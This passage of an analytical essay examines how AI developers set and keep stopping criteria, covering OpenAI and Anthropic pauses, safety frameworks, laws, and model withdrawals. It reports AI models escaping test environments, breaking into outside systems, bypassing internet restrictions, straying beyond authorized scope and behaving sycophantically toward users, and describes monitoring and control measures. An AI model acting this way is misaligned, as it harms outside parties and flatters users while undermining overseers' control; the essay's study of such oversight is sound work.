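The remaining commitment also applies mainly when pausing would harm the developer least. A developer far ahead of its rivals can pause for three months and still be ahead, while one in a close race might lose customers and staff. A pause also does the most good when nobody else has a model as capable, but Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and companies in a race seldom feel safely ahead.

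UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to the article. This plan has a date and an action, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would satisfy the company.

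### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

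These conditions limit OpenAI more than an unwritten freedom to respond would, and the public announcement would make it hard for the company to lower its safeguards quietly. Still, the least careful developer with a similar model would determine how far those safeguards could fall.

The condition about overall risk may also restrain each company less than it seems. If the first unprotected release of a dangerous model adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and each later one adds half a point, ten more companies could follow, each saying correctly that its own release adds little. Together they would add another 5 points. OpenAI has since proposed capability limits for the whole industry, which would avoid this problem, but it has left open how anyone would enforce them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

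In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It now handles that risk through the usage rules for its products. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions.

### A rewrite after the threshold came into view

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Another of its models had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would update its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the framework's text dates from December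 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, the company concluded under the 2025 framework that Astra had reached that level. The post has a section on the safeguards required for Critical capabilities. This may be the specification that the 2025 framework called for before development could continue. If so, OpenAI wrote the condition for continuing when it already had a model at the Critical level.

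On September 28 OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and no revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI has instead published several useful descriptions of its new safeguards, but an employee or regulator who wanted to know what would make the company stop would still have to read them alongside a framework that OpenAI considers outdated.

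### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI wrote in its September 28 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documents should be necessary before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a defensible, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries with a high risk of accidents have used safety cases for years.

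A safety case, unlike a kill criterion, sets out why a project may continue. If a developer actually required one, training would stop by default whenever the argument was incomplete. That would help with dangers nobody had thought of when writing the thresholds. But the people who want to continue usually write the argument, as the Pentagon does when it certifies a weapon after a cost breach.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it does not yet require them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's guidelines recommend that developers track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and set "specific blocking thresholds", but give no figures for them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

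On November 18 OpenAI described a broader system in *Managing frontier AI risk* that divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in sealed environments. Employees then use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Finally, the company offers it to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them.

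The reviews resemble the gates in product development, and they improve on a single check before release because a model can do harm while employees are using it. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. But the standard isn't a number. The 35 seconds in the headline is the time within which a central control system can cut off a model's output after someone orders it to stop, and it doesn't determine when OpenAI must give that order.

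OpenAI has one rule with a time limit that forces a decision. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is close to a complete kill criterion because it has a measurement, a deadline, an action and people responsible for it, and the activity stops if they remain uncertain. But the rule applies to a particular task or training run, and the model can continue elsewhere.

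Even this rule may be hard to keep. On September 20, an agent in a training run used a flaw in its environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run was stopped only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reported. If OpenAI regarded the alert as a likely violation of a critical boundary, it exceeded its limit by about two hours.

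Outsiders now have some part in the reviews. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from the inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

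Published findings would make it harder for managers to hide bad results by continuing, the problem described in the reputation models. The evaluators would still differ from a drug trial's monitoring committee, because they will report on questions agreed with OpenAI, and no agreed result obliges the company to stop.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closest to making developers follow their own stopping criteria. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But developers set their own thresholds and may change them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

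A developer may therefore keep some of its promises outside the document that the law makes binding. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under the California law. This document commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it does not include the words "halt further development." Those words appear only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A court might read the two documents together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices, or it might decide that the law covers only the one the company named.

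The legal document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Both definitions describe the harm to prevent, but neither specifies the test result at which a developer should stop.

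The fine is small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, more than 80,000 times the maximum for one violation. Bad publicity or a court order might matter more. California sued OpenAI that November, and ITPro reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case may show how closely a court is willing to examine a developer's safety practices.

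Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties that the code helps companies meet are mandatory. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Because each company writes its own definition of acceptable risk, the Commission would have to show either that the company broke its definition or that the definition was inadequate.

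New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a stopping condition set by law rather than by the developer. The final version dropped the ban and is closer to California's approach, which requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

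None of the three laws sets a test result at which a developer must stop. They can make a company more honest about its criterion, and California and the EU can penalize it for breaking a criterion that is in force. But a company that first changes its criterion and explains why can usually continue.

### Learning or escalation

Developers have good reasons to revise these documents. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would predict real danger, and a company that kept to a badly chosen threshold for years would be making the same mistake as the company that treated its $80 million budget as a kill criterion. But a company that changes a rule because it has invested too much to obey it is escalating its commitment. Readers often can't tell from the published reasons whether a revision is justified or an escalation, because a committed manager sincerely believes in the case for continuing.

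The direction in which a company changes its rules is some evidence of whether it is only learning. If it is, it can't know beforehand which way its next revision will go, for the same reason that it can't expect a trial to raise its forecast on average. If outsiders could reliably predict that a rule will loosen whenever a model gets near it, the company is probably doing more than learning. Some loosening may be innocent, since a developer may deliberately start with a strict rule and relax it as its tests improve. But it could announce that plan at the start and describe the evidence that would justify relaxing the rule.

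A more direct test is to apply the old rule and the new one to the same models. On the day it changes its framework, a developer would publish what each version requires for every model it is training or about to release. If the requirements are the same, the change is routine. If the old rule requires a halt and the new one doesn't, the developer would have to keep the old rule for that model and apply the new one only to later models. An exception would need new evidence about the model or its safeguards, confirmed by someone with no stake in the release.

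Anthropic's May 2025 change would probably have needed such a comparison, since it narrowed a security standard just before a model had to meet it. The removal of the pause pledge is harder to judge. Anthropic had learned that its rivals and the government had not followed its example, which is relevant to the value of stopping but isn't evidence that its models were safer than it had thought. Outsiders can't tell whether the old pledge would have stopped any model in February 2026. Anthropic said its tests could not settle whether some thresholds had been crossed, which suggests that the question was at least close.

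OpenAI began its rewrite after it could see the threshold approaching, which makes the timing suspicious. So far the company has mostly added safeguards, including monitoring that increases the computing power used by the monitored models by about 20%. That doesn't look like loosening the rules, though OpenAI could also use the stronger monitoring as a reason to drop the instruction to halt. When the new framework appears, readers can check whether a Critical model still triggers a halt in development, what ends the halt, and whether Astra would have met that condition on September 1.

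## What AI developers did when stopping was at issue

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each paused or delayed work on an advanced AI model because of safety or security concerns. These decisions are the best evidence so far of whether developers will stop when they have something to lose by it. Most followed an incident or a new judgment by company leaders. As far as outsiders can tell, only OpenAI's slowdown of its model Astra followed a threshold the company had already written down.

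### The pause after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first imposed strict controls on its computing infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" and began briefing its Safety and Security Committee regularly. It also stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work and restarted what it considered safe.

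On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. Smaller training runs had since resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

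No published criterion required this pause. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, at High, a rating that doesn't require training to stop. Its framework had no rule about a model that attacks another company during testing.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that such a rule could have worked earlier. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand which signs would halt a training run, it might have stopped before anyone outside the company was affected. But warnings are easier to pick out once investigators know about a break-in, and a rule strict enough to catch them might also have stopped many harmless runs.

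The pause ended when OpenAI decided that its new requirements for isolation, monitoring and aligned behavior were in place. It wrote those requirements during the pause, so nobody could have known in July what it would take to resume. The company said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the cost.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had written its Critical threshold for cybersecurity well before it tested Astra. On the night of August 6, after a few days of test results, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for not waiting for certainty, since a manager committed to a project can usually find a reason to ask for one more test.

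OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, while other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company told the White House voluntarily, and that this was possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

The framework requires a halt only until safeguards are specified, and the August 7 announcement already listed new controls. OpenAI could therefore argue that the halt ended the day it began and that the partial pause went further than the rule required. But a reader who took "halt further development" literally would have expected all work on Astra to stop.

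Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release the model eventually. A trial of the billing system was worth paying for only if a bad result could change the decision. By that standard, the tests of Astra's safeguards had limited value because, at least publicly, they could affect when OpenAI released the model and with what restrictions, but not whether it did.

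When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, it also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, Astra never tried to, while Sol tried 56% of the time.

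This is a large improvement, but if each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who made ten attempts would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including programs that detect misuse. But because the company had not published a minimum refusal rate, outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% comfortably met its standard or was the best result available when Astra was otherwise ready.

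The rollout began on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That was 27 days after the slowdown was announced. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems, and it warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The restrictions therefore make the product less useful to some customers.

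### The September pause

Less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another of its research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Reports differ on the date of the incident. Singh, reporting for Reuters on October 23, gave September 2 and cited OpenAI's blog post. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) gave September 20, also from an OpenAI report. 日本時事新聞 gave September 20 as well, along with the times at which OpenAI detected the activity and stopped the run.

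The incident more likely happened on September 20 than on September 2. The Associated Press reported the pause late that month in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), and OpenAI had announced it by September 25. If the incident had happened on September 2, OpenAI would have begun rolling out Astra the next day and kept training its strongest models for about three weeks before stopping. A missing zero in a short news item would explain the earlier date. There may also have been two incidents, but none of these reports mentions a second one.

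If the incident happened on September 20, OpenAI paused within five days and resumed on October 1, so the pause lasted between six and 11 days. If it happened on September 2, OpenAI was slow to react to a serious warning. The cause of the pause is also less certain than the Reuters account implies, because the Associated Press linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed government websites over the summer. Public attention to those sites may have mattered as much as the new incident.

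OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered the training run in which the incident happened. Nothing published in advance required the company to stop all training of its most capable models, so the wider pause was a new decision, stricter than the rule.

During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access for the training of its most advanced models and had teams of AI agents test its defenses. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. By then it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

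The day before that announcement, METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, published several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organizations did the review between July 21 and August 11 and assessed the system as it had stood on or before July 21. Their findings describe the monitoring around the time of the Hugging Face break-in, before OpenAI's overhaul, so they don't show that OpenAI resumed too early.

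OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Each had sent one researcher, and their public summary was much shorter than the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could also remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what it had removed. The review shows that outsiders can find problems the company has missed, but it can't establish whether the October safeguards were good enough. OpenAI seems to have based its decision to resume on its own tests.

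### Models that stayed inside the company

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), which relied on a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI may have given up more in this decision than in its others, because it dropped a planned product instead of delaying an experiment. The decision also shows that the company's tests could produce an unwelcome result. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it respected the limits of its tasks, so releasing a successor that was worse at this would have been awkward. OpenAI had made staying within scope a focus of its testing, but it had not published a score below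 which it would withhold a model.

Meta also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown. A company that wants to avoid a binding rule benefits from showing that it can restrain itself, which is a reason to ask for details before counting the delay as strong evidence.

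Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This was the longest delay of the year. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks, for several weeks. It described the pause on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after finding that its models had reached real outside systems during safety tests.

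In its August risk report, Anthropic described an internal model, Model 2, that was stronger than its released ones. The company had no current plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in its models. A kill criterion based on such a test would stop working as the models became more capable, since two models with the top score can differ greatly in ability.

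Keeping a model private protects the public from misuse by customers, but the developer can still use it to write code and design experiments for the next model. An AI analyst quoted by Axios argued that Anthropic would probably pull ahead if other companies slowed down and it did not pause internally. A company can therefore withhold a model from sale without slowing its investment in the same course of action.

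### Anthropic's delay of its next generation

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next pretraining run (the first stage of training a model) by six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had forced the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and to improve its alignment.

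The decision was at least five weeks old by then. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, published on October 26, said the company had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). The prospectus listed such delays as a risk to revenue and to the company's position against rivals. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, notes that nobody outside the company ever saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

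Anthropic has made other sacrifices for safety. It moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models' abilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were moving in November, including several senior leaders. It also paused the general release of new models until its tools for detecting misuse improved, which delayed some launches. The pause cannot have covered every model, since Tech Trenches notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

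Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The pace of progress also supports his view. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Anthropic may lose less than six weeks of progress, because it can spend part of the delay on research that improves the eventual training run.

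Revenue gives another way to estimate the cost. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the same share applied to that quarter, recent models brought in about $1 billion a week. If a six-week gap before the next generation sent a tenth of those sales to rivals, the delay would cost about $0.6 billion. That is a large sum for a precaution, but less than 1% of the $81.3 billion the company had just raised.

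According to Anthropic's explanation, no threshold in its safety framework triggered the delay. Constantin reports that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, but Amodei did not give this as the reason. He presented the delay as a way to hold the company to a higher standard, while arguing that a general pause in AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

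In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) did name a condition for stopping completely. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise includes an action and a decision maker but no measurement, threshold or date. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. Any company that has escalated its commitment could sincerely make the same promise, because it still believes the project will work.

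In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law that could block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had removed a similar pledge from its own policy in February. Removing the pledge and asking for the law are consistent if a halt is useful only when rivals must halt too. Both also fit thezvi's reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. The six-week delay is a partial exception, since Anthropic did not wait for rivals to delay too.

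### The 16% rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* puts the company's valuation at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, so the rise added roughly $260 billion. The project terminations that Statman and Sepe studied brought an average gain of 1.24% when announced. These gains alone don't show that investors reward AI developers for stopping.

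There are several reasons not to attribute that day's rise in Anthropic's share price to the delay. Investors had known about the delay since October, so if the price already reflected the prospectus, only new information, such as the longer minimum or the call for legislation, should have moved it. MSCI was also due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7% that morning, so much of the gain came later in the day, as the close approached.

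Joining an index doesn't always raise a share price. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) mentions that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100. But Anthropic's share price was already unstable. It opened 34% above the offer price on the first day, then fell below it before recovering. One day's movement in such a stock is weak evidence of the effect of any single piece of news.

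Even if the delay cost $6 billion, ten times the estimate above, that would be less than 0.4% of the company's value before the announcement. Nobody could detect a loss of that size on a day when the share price moved by 16%. The rise shows only that a developer can announce a six-week delay without an obvious penalty from shareholders. It doesn't show how they would react to an indefinite halt, which could threaten most of the expected revenue.

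### Two readings of the record

In each case below, the company itself decided to stop and, if it has resumed, when to do so.

| What stopped | Trigger | Written criterion beforehand | Length | What ended it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models | Hugging Face break-in | none that required it | two weeks; largest run until August 28 | new security and alignment requirements | "great cost and delays", no figure |
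| Parts of the work on Astra | tests could not rule out the Critical level | yes, in the safety framework | 27 days to the start of the rollout | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | later release, restricted cyber abilities |
| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | a model's internet access; perhaps also the government websites | only for the affected run | six to 11 days, until October 1 | internet access blocked and defenses tested | delayed research, no figure |
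| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | model did not reliably stay within its scope | no published score | open-ended | no end reported | the planned October release |
| Anthropic's release of Mythos | danger of misuse | unclear | February to June | unclear | part of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | models reached outside systems in tests | unclear | several weeks | unclear | unclear |
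| Anthropic's next pretraining run | no incident; wish for better security and alignment | none that required it | at least six weeks, to January | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress | weeks of its lead |
| Meta's Muse model | safety and security concerns | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

One reading is that developers do stop, even when it sets them back. No law required any of these decisions. OpenAI stopped twice in about two months, and the September pause covered more of its work than its own alert rule required. OpenAI also withheld a planned product. These companies diverted engineers and computing power that could have gone into the next model in a close race. Executives who cared only about staying ahead would probably have fixed the problems while training continued.

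The other reading is that the stops were short and voluntary, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a criterion required something more painful. Most lasted days or weeks. OpenAI had said it would release Astra before it finished testing the safeguards, and Anthropic went on selling new models while it delayed its next training run. Outsiders also learned of several decisions late. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and took three weeks to announce that training had resumed in October.

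The rational test helps explain why a pause is easier than the stops described earlier. When the London Stock Exchange canceled Taurus, it lost nearly everything it had spent. An AI developer that pauses for two weeks keeps its model, data and staff, and loses only time. If the pause also prevents a second break-in, it may be worthwhile even for a company that never intends to cancel anything. These pauses are weak evidence against escalation of commitment, because the companies did not have to accept that a large investment had failed.

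A stop that a developer chooses can be as sincere as one that a rule requires. The frameworks mostly list dangerous abilities, but several of the 2026 problems involved models' behavior during training and testing. The developers had no criteria for some of these problems because they had not expected them, and stopping anyway was better than pointing out that no rule applied. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which it described after the first break-in, turned that incident into a criterion for the next one.

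But a company that decides for itself when to stop can choose to do so only when stopping is easy. Suppose a developer meets ten serious warnings in a year, pauses for the four that are easy to fix, and continues through the six that would take months. Its public record would show the four pauses but not the six decisions to continue, because companies rarely announce those. In one known case, work continued despite warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and only an investigation after the harm brought this to light.

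That leaves Astra as the only clear test of a published threshold, and the result is mixed. OpenAI acted before it was certain, added safeguards and limited what customers could do, but it never stopped all work on the model. Even if everyone agreed that OpenAI had honored the criterion, one case would prove little, because a company that kept such promises only half the time would still have a 50% chance of passing its first test.

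Anthropic's January deadline could provide another test, because the company has said it will extend the delay if its security work falls short. An extension would be informative, especially if a rival released a stronger model in the meantime. If training starts on time, outsiders will not know whether the security work met a demanding standard unless Anthropic publishes the standard and lets someone else check the result.

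## Withdrawing an AI system that people already use

Nearly all the pauses of 2026 concerned training runs or models that had not yet reached customers. Halting before release mainly hurts the developer. A rollback also takes the system away from people who have come to rely on it, and it may require staff and procedures that the system has replaced.

Those costs can make it reasonable to keep a system that nobody should have released. Suppose a hospital group replaces the staff who book appointments with an AI system. It saves $5 million a year in wages, but its extra booking errors cost $7 million a year, $1 million in empty clinics and $6 million in patients' delayed treatment and lost working time. If a trial had shown this before the changeover, the group would have had good reason not to go ahead. After the changeover, going back would save $2 million a year but require $6 million to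 hire and train new staff, so it would take three years to pay for itself. If a better system is due in two years, keeping the bad one until then is cheaper, even with the patients' losses counted in full.

If the group counts only its own costs, the system seems to leave it $4 million a year better off. The harm to patients is also hard to detect. If staff got 2% of bookings wrong and the system gets 3% wrong, a patient with a bad booking can't tell whether a person would have made the same mistake. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the group would need to compare about 3,800 bookings by the system with 3,800 by staff, but it no longer has staff making bookings.

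### A rollback within days

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to release the update.

The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. It released the version based on the favorable test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns.

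User approval was a poor measure in this case because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made it more agreeable, and the company then took users' approval as evidence that the update was good. A kill criterion based on the same ratings would probably have let the update through.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

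OpenAI could roll back the update on its own, and it did so though no published criterion required it. The rollback was also about as easy as a rollback can be, because the earlier version was still available, users had had only a few days to get used to the new one, and the company kept GPT-4o itself.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly and user tests looked good. The promise gives testers' doubts more weight, but it applies only to launches, and OpenAI did not say what would make it withdraw a version already in use.

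### Users who would not give up GPT-4o

Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. One user, who called the model a partner in a creative business, described losing it without notice as "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these reactions were among ChatGPT's users.

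The time users had spent learning how GPT-4o behaved was a sunk cost, but the time they would need to adapt to another model was not, so OpenAI had reason to consider it. A few weeks' notice would have reduced that time.

OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o for failing a test, so restoring it was not clearly an escalation of commitment. But there was a safety argument for removing it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Any users who rely too much on a model will be among those who object most to losing it. A developer that treats protest as evidence of a model's value could therefore keep it because of the overreliance that is a reason to withdraw it.

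In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed a partial withdrawal. ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This limited the risk without retiring GPT-4o, but Wu reports that the switching became part of the dispute.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The company explained that newer models now offered more of the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates the demand, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and could not choose the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users the previous spring, and 0.1% of that number would be half a million people.

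People protested again, and a petition to keep the model reportedly gathered more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. It had spent the months in between preparing a replacement, much as Peter Rawlins did before he asked the London Stock Exchange's board to cancel Taurus.

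Even so, the retirement has taken almost a year. The dates in the table come from OpenAI, Wu and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report. Other companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Date | Where GPT-4o ended or is due to end |
|---|---|
| February 13, 2026 | ChatGPT, for most users |
| February 17, 2026 | API, the version used in ChatGPT |
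| April 3, 2026 | chatbots that business and education customers had built inside ChatGPT |
| October 23, 2026 | API, the original version from May 2024 |
| January 14, 2027 | API, the last two dated versions of the main model |

Some supporters of GPT-4o now ask OpenAI to publish the model's weights, 量子位 reports. In October a campaigner compared the request to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running GPT-4o, but once people had copied them, nobody could withdraw the model.

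### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The system used a fixed formula, not machine learning. It divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

For example, someone might earn $26,000 in six months, lose her job and then correctly claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The formula spread her income evenly over the year, so it counted $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. Unless she could show otherwise, the government would demand some of her benefits back. Some demands covered years as far back as 2010–11, for which many people no longer had payslips.

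In November 2014, before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging income in this way "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. A different department, the Department of Human Services, designed and ran the scheme. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

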